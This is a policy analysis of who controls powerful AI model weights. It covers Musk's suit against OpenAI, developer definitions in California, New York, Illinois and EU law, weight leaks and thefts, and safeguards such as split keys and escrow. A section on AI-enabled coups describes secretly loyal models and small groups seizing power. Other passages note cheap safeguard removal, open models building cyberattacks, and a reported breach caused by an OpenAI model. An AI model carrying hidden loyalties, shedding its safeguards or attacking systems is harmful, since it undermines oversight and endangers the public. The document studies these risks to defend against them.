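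Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that regulators were examining xAI after its chatbot Grok spread sexualised images. The article appeared two days after the SpaceX deal, but the scandal began before the deal, so SpaceX's ownership did not cause it.

Musk was in charge of xAI, X and SpaceX throughout, so xAI is a poor test of what a new owner does to safety promises. It is better evidence that the same leader can drop a promise without a sale. The purchase also changed little under SB 53. The law counts the revenue of companies under common control, so SpaceX's sales probably counted towards xAI's total before SpaceX owned it. xAI had to comply with its framework before and after the deal, but SpaceX could rewrite that framework once it owned xAI.

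### Musk's claim that his donations bound OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2024) puts his donations at more than $50 million. He later claimed that this money had bound OpenAI to its original purpose. According to Hetzner (2024), he argued that the non-profit couldn't legally convert into a corporation without violating its founding purpose.

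Elon Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in February 2024, alleged breach of contract and fiduciary duty. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Drops Lawsuit Against OpenAI One Day Before Hearing* reports that he withdrew it the day before a judge was due to consider dismissing it. He sued again in federal court that August. The claims that reached trial were that OpenAI and its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them.

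After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that he filed four years after his last contribution. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. According to Local News Matters, the claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the breach of trust. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but no appeal ruling appears to have followed.

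The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They therefore didn't decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they didn't reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival.

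The open question matters to anyone who funds a charity that trains models. Musk's side could say that early donations paid for the research and reputation on which everything later depended, and that founders can't turn a charity's assets into private wealth. But investors' billions paid for nearly all the training of OpenAI's most valuable models, and a gift of $38 million is a weak basis for controlling weights trained years later with other people's money. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) also reports that OpenAI's non-profit was due to receive a stake worth roughly $130 billion in the new corporation.

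A donor who wants a say over future models should get a signed gift agreement that defines the models, lists the forbidden uses and requires a recipient who breaks the terms to return the money or pass it to another charity. Such an agreement gives the donor a contractual interest and therefore a clearer right to sue, though the donor still has to use that right promptly.

### What the attorneys general required

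The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had more power than Musk because they supervise charities. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to convert its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that its non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with both officials, it announced that the non-profit would keep control.

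Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the restructuring, on several conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The safety committee that can halt releases belongs to the foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the corporation. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes.

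These terms are stronger than an ordinary charter because public officials can enforce them and OpenAI can't remove them by shareholder vote. Enforcement still depends on people who may not want a confrontation. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board when the deal took effect. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the foundation controls the corporation "in form", but describes OpenAI in practice as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". Obsolete similarly said the plan would turn the non-profit from an active manager into a shareholder that can hire and fire.

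The conditions bind OpenAI and its foundation, so a company that bought a set of OpenAI's weights wouldn't have to set up a safety committee. The duty to give notice could let the attorneys general object to a major sale before it happens, but it might not apply to the sale of a single model or to a non-exclusive licence like Microsoft's.

### Who counts as the developer after a transfer

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new company that buys the weights and leaves them unchanged hasn't trained a model, so it has no duties under the law.

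A buyer that has trained frontier models is already a frontier developer. If it is large enough, it needs a framework that applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models". A purchased model could count as one of these, but the law doesn't specify whether a developer's models are those it trained or those it owns. For the same reason, a seller that "trained" a model may no longer have to manage its risks after selling every copy.

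Fine-tuning may not bring a buyer under the law either. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and the buyer fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^24. The law adds the two amounts to decide whether the result is a frontier model, and the total is well above the threshold of 10^26. But the definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". The buyer has used only 3% of the threshold, so it can argue that it isn't a frontier developer. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than this, so a test based on computing power misses one of the most dangerous changes a new holder could make.

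The words "initiated the training of" could extend the law to a sponsor that commissions a model from a laboratory, or only to the laboratory that starts the run. California's attorney general can't settle this by regulation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer and replaced it with yearly recommendations to the legislature from another department.

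The duty to write a framework and the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates might include major investors. A small developer can therefore acquire new duties when a large company buys its shares, and a failing developer can lose them when its revenue drops, even though it is also becoming less able to protect its weights.

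Under SB 53, a transfer can also count as a deployment, which requires the developer to publish a report on the model. A developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software, so selling the weights to another company fits the definition. But the law makes an exception for transfers whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model, and a buyer that planned to keep training it could try to rely on that exception.

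New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 define a developer in almost the same way. Under both, a "person" can be a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", so a consortium can be a developer, but the term covers only nongovernmental bodies, which excludes a government agency that trains or takes over a model. The RAISE Act also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so a federal customer could in principle negotiate away part of it.

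### Reporting a change of owner

New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to register and name their main owners from 1 January 2027. California doesn't require registration (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer name its owners? | No | Yes | Yes |
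| Regular renewal | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Extra renewal when ownership of the model changes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Who can sue over safety breaches | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a private company to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company only has to name holders of 50% or more, although federal securities rules already make most holders above 5% public. The developer must file again "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same phrase.

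Of the three laws, New York's comes closest to tracking weights when they change hands, through its registration requirement, but it has two gaps. The requirement applies to large frontier developers, so a buyer that has never trained a frontier model doesn't have to register. The seller would have to file a new statement, but it must list only its own name, address, owners and contacts, not the buyer's name. New York's regulator can ask for more information, so it could close the second gap by adding the buyer's identity to its form.

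The word "ownership" creates the other gap. A non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer ownership, so most licence-and-hire deals wouldn't trigger a filing. A seller might even dispute that it had owned the model, since the law recognises few property rights in weights.

The fine for failing to register in New York is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Illinois's audits may be more useful after a share purchase, because an outside auditor will check every year whether the developer still follows its own framework, though the auditor won't decide whether the new owner was right to weaken it.

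### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This definition covers commissioned models more clearly than California's wording does. If a company pays a university to train a model and then sells it under its own brand, the company is the provider. Public authorities can also be providers, although the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

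When a consortium makes a model, its coordinator is usually the provider under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, though the consortium itself may be. The partners should name the responsible party in their contract, because a consortium often dissolves when its grant ends, while the model may stay in use for years.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The model in the earlier example took 3 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 10^26, and the buyer's fine-tuning run would have to be more than 33 times larger to exceed it. The Commission set the threshold high so that thousands of small businesses wouldn't have to meet rules meant for the largest developers. That is a reasonable aim, but the threshold has the same gap as SB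 53, because it doesn't cover a change that removes safeguards with little computing power.

The Act is least clear about whether a company is a provider if it buys finished weights and sells access to them unchanged under its own brand. The company hasn't developed the model or had anyone develop it, and the seller may already have placed the model on the market, which the Act defines as making it available there for the first time. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act treats anyone who puts their own name on the system as its provider. It has no matching rule for general-purpose models and no counterpart to New York's list of owners. A buyer that used the weights only inside its own business might not be a provider.

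## How powerful models could reach holders who answer to no one

An unaccountable holder is someone with a usable copy of a model whom no court, regulator, board or contract partner can in practice identify, inspect or stop. An anonymous criminal fits this description, and so could the head of an AI laboratory or a security agency whose overseers can't see what they do with the model. A company that buys finished weights doesn't fit it, even though the main American and European AI laws may not cover the company, because a regulator can still find it and a court can still give it orders.

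### Leaks by trusted recipients

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it only to approved researchers and government organisations. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody appears to have publicly identified the leaker. Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could download the model, tamper with it and use it as they liked, and that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak. Hobbyists soon ran the smallest version on laptops. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but that July it published a stronger successor, Llama 2.

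Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reports. The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. The copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can show a file's source, which may have helped Mistral trace the leak.

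Neither leak led to a publicly known disaster. Both models were weak by today's standards, and both companies gave away comparable models. But a model that could break into hospital networks would have spread just as fast.

### Thefts and break-ins

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft involving general-purpose models. But models from NovelAI, a small company with an image generator, circulated online after a break-in in October 2022.

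A more worrying breach occurred in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), intruders got into a number of customer accounts, and the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of them. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Later that month, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

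In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) reports that investigators linked the first breach to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. The group was apparently after access codes it could resell, so it may have found the weights by chance. Fireworks doesn't appear to have named the models, so outsiders can't judge how capable they were.

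Some intruders use a model without copying its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that outsiders gained access in April 2026 to a model Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. They don't appear to have copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

Rivals can also reproduce part of a model's ability by distillation, training their own model on its answers. Better protection for the weights file doesn't prevent this. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

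### Buyers, foreign users, insiders and states

There is no public record of anyone selling frontier weights to a hidden buyer. The nearest case is Character.AI's bankruptcy. A newly formed shell company won the auction for much weaker models, and the judge had to insist on learning who was behind the company.

Transfers abroad are common because every public release of a model's weights makes them available in other countries. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms banned military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them. No one appears to have documented a transfer of a closed frontier model's weights to a foreign government against the developer's wishes.

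Developers routinely run new models internally before customers get them, which gives insiders exclusive use for a time. No insider is known to have used such a model to seize power. In a much smaller incident in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations, and xAI said someone had changed its standing instructions without permission. Users noticed quickly because Grok was public, but far fewer people could notice a change to an internal model.

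States can also use models without the suppliers being able to see how they are used, as the US military did with Claude. Holding these states to account then depends on courts, inspectors and legislators with access to classified systems.

Nobody appears to have published reliable probability estimates for any of these routes. There are too few known cases to calculate a rate, and both the attackers and the protections change with each generation of models. Leaks by trusted recipients are the best documented route, but this may only be because leakers post what they take, while thieves have reason to conceal it.

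### Why a few powerful holders might be the greater danger

OpenAI's board gave in to its staff in November 2023 because the company was worth little without them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could end this kind of dependence. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do that work, they write, a very small group or even one person might seize power over a country, including an established democracy.

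They describe several ways AI would make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could train models with a secret loyalty, and the army that later used them might not find it. A small group might also have sole access to a model better than any human expert at developing weapons, planning strategy or attacking computer networks.

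*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three forms an AI-enabled coup could take. Plotters could take over existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

If this argument is right, legal ownership of the weights matters less than access to them and control over the people who train them. A chief executive who personally owns none of the weights could still order a secret change, while a funder who owns them but has no access to the training could not order one and probably wouldn't detect one.

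The argument depends on strong assumptions. Models have to surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and they have to obey whoever controls them. If they didn't obey, the danger would come from the models themselves. One group also has to be far enough ahead that nobody else's models can counter its own. Armies and ministries also have to hand important work to AI without good checks on who commands it. This last condition is the easiest to prevent, because governments can decide how they deploy AI before anyone has a model that could be used for a coup.

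Software can't supply the vehicles, fuel and maintenance crews that an army needs. This is a good objection to the idea of a private AI army in the near future, but a weaker one in the case of an elected leader, who already commands the state's forces and may only need officials to stop resisting.

Other critics worry about the remedies, because politicians who fear a rival's coup could install their own allies to supervise AI laboratories or rush to build powerful AI first. Any plan that puts a single body in charge of all frontier models has this weakness, even if that body starts with good intentions.

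### Why wide access might be worse

Publishing the weights would prevent a monopoly, but it would also give them to everyone who wants to do harm. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, calls this risk "persistent and irreversible". It describes tests of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose safeguards barely hindered the tests.

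One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. Each GLM-5.2 run cost about $46, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target.

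Cheap attacks are also possible outside simulations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study of the web browser Firefox, whose developers had published security fixes that users hadn't yet received in an update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders benefit from open weights as well. OpenAI said in July 2026 that one of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company analysed the attack by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials it mentioned never left the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*,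 2026).

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, points out that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it had the machines and specialists to run a large model during an emergency.

The US government has so far not restricted open weights. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks, but The Next Web reports that the scheme does not yet cover open models.

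Whether wide access or exclusive control is more dangerous depends on what a model can do. Wide access looks worse when a model can help make a pathogen, because one malicious user could cause enormous harm and a software update can't protect the public from a disease. Exclusive control looks worse when a model is good at military planning or automated AI research, because an ordinary person gains little from a copy, while an organisation with an army or a vast number of chips could gain a great deal. Cyberattacks fall in between, because defenders can fix many weaknesses if they get the best models first and have enough time.

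### How much a few months' lead is worth

Open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones, so some people think it hardly matters who controls a particular model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model that reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

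The gap between open and closed models is wider for cyberattacks. AISI measured it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 had matched the best closed models of half a year earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest closed American models.

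The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

These comparisons start from the day a closed model became available, but its developer had it earlier. Suppose Anthropic's staff had used Fable 5.1 for 90 days before its release. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after that release, so the staff would have had this level of ability for about five months before anyone could download it:

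90 + 64 = 154 days

With a six-month gap in cyber ability, the same 90 days would give insiders a lead of about nine months.

Before a frontier model is released, its holder could use it to find weaknesses that nobody else's tools can find. They might also have a version from before safety training, which refuses very little, and could use the model to speed up research on the next one. Outsiders wouldn't know what to prepare for. The Firefox attacks relied on the short delay between a published fix and an update, so a holder with a lead of several months could do a lot of damage.

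How long the advantage lasts depends on the holder. A thief's copy doesn't improve unless the thief also has chips and skilled staff, and free models will probably overtake it within a year. Insiders at a leading developer can renew their lead because they keep training new models. The claim that free models make control unimportant is therefore fairly convincing for a model that was stolen or sold in a bankruptcy, at least after the first few months, but much less convincing for models held by the people running a leading developer.

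### What each remedy stops and misses

| Remedy | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Many thefts and careless leaks | Misuse by people with authorised access |
| Sealed hardware | Copying by hosts and business partners | Harmful requests and distillation |
| Split keys | One person unlocking the weights alone | Collusion, and copying after the weights are unlocked |
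| Escrow with a trustee | Loss of the model when a developer fails | Every other copy |
| Buyer screening | Sales to hidden or careless buyers | Thieves and people who download public weights |
| Export controls | Lawful business transfers abroad | Published weights and holders at home |
| Verified deletion | Copies kept on known machines | Copies nobody knows about |

The best-known security standard for weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. It sets out five levels of protection, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. A funder or licensor can write one of these levels into a contract. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others had made no public promise.

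Another weakness is timing, since someone may already have the weights by the time a developer acts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that will adopt measures based on RAND's advice only "if and when" it sees evidence that its models have certain dangerous abilities.

Sealed hardware could let a partner run a model without being able to copy it. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area inside the chip, so the company that owns the machine can't read them. The chip receives the decryption key only after it proves, with a digital signature, that it is running approved software.

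*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Some of its authors disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services. The module is a proposal for new hardware, so developers can't rely on it yet.

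Sealed hardware also gives power to whoever holds the keys. If Claude Gov had run on chips that needed regular approval from Anthropic, the company could have enforced its two bans inside the Pentagon. The department feared that kind of interference, so a military customer would probably refuse such chips.

Splitting the key among several parties would keep that power from any one of them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of five parties should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random curve that equals 7 when x is zero:

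y = 7 + 2x + x²

The first party gets the point (1, 10), the second gets (2, 15), the third gets (3, 22), and so on. Any three points are enough to work out the curve and therefore the key. Many different curves pass through any two points, so two parties can't tell which one is right. Real systems use very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

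A university, its sponsor and three independent bodies could each hold a share of the key to the weights, with any three shares enough to unlock them. Whoever operates the machine could then copy the unlocked weights, so split keys work best with sealed hardware. It also matters who holds the shares. Five directors who owe their jobs to the same founder offer little protection against that founder, and a group of five rivals might block an urgent safety fix.

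In an escrow arrangement, an independent trustee keeps a copy of the weights and releases it only after an agreed event, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Software customers have used escrow for decades. It could keep a company's preserved models in someone's care after the company closes, and protect a licensee that has no copy of its own. The trustee also becomes a target for thieves. Storing only the encrypted file with the trustee, and the key shares elsewhere, would reduce that risk.

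US foreign-investment review doesn't cover American buyers, and New York's ownership filings don't have to name a model's new holder. A law could address this gap in buyer screening by requiring a regulator or bankruptcy judge to find out who ultimately owns the buyer and whether the buyer can protect the weights. The same check would have to apply to every resale.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from friendly countries. The rule exempted published weights, because a licence can't stop people abroad from downloading them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

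The threshold was a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI's rough estimates are 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. On those figures, the rule would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index.

Deletion is the hardest remedy to check because an inspector can't prove that no other copy exists. The inspector can check a known machine by filling all of its storage with random data, which leaves no room for hidden weights, and making the machine send the data back. But a former partner could still have a copy on a drive the inspector doesn't know about.

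Deletion is easier to verify if the weights have always been encrypted outside sealed hardware. Destroying the key then makes every copy useless, wherever it is. With the five shares described above, three parties would have to destroy theirs, because the remaining two couldn't recover the key. But this works only if the parties set it up before the first copy leaves the developer.
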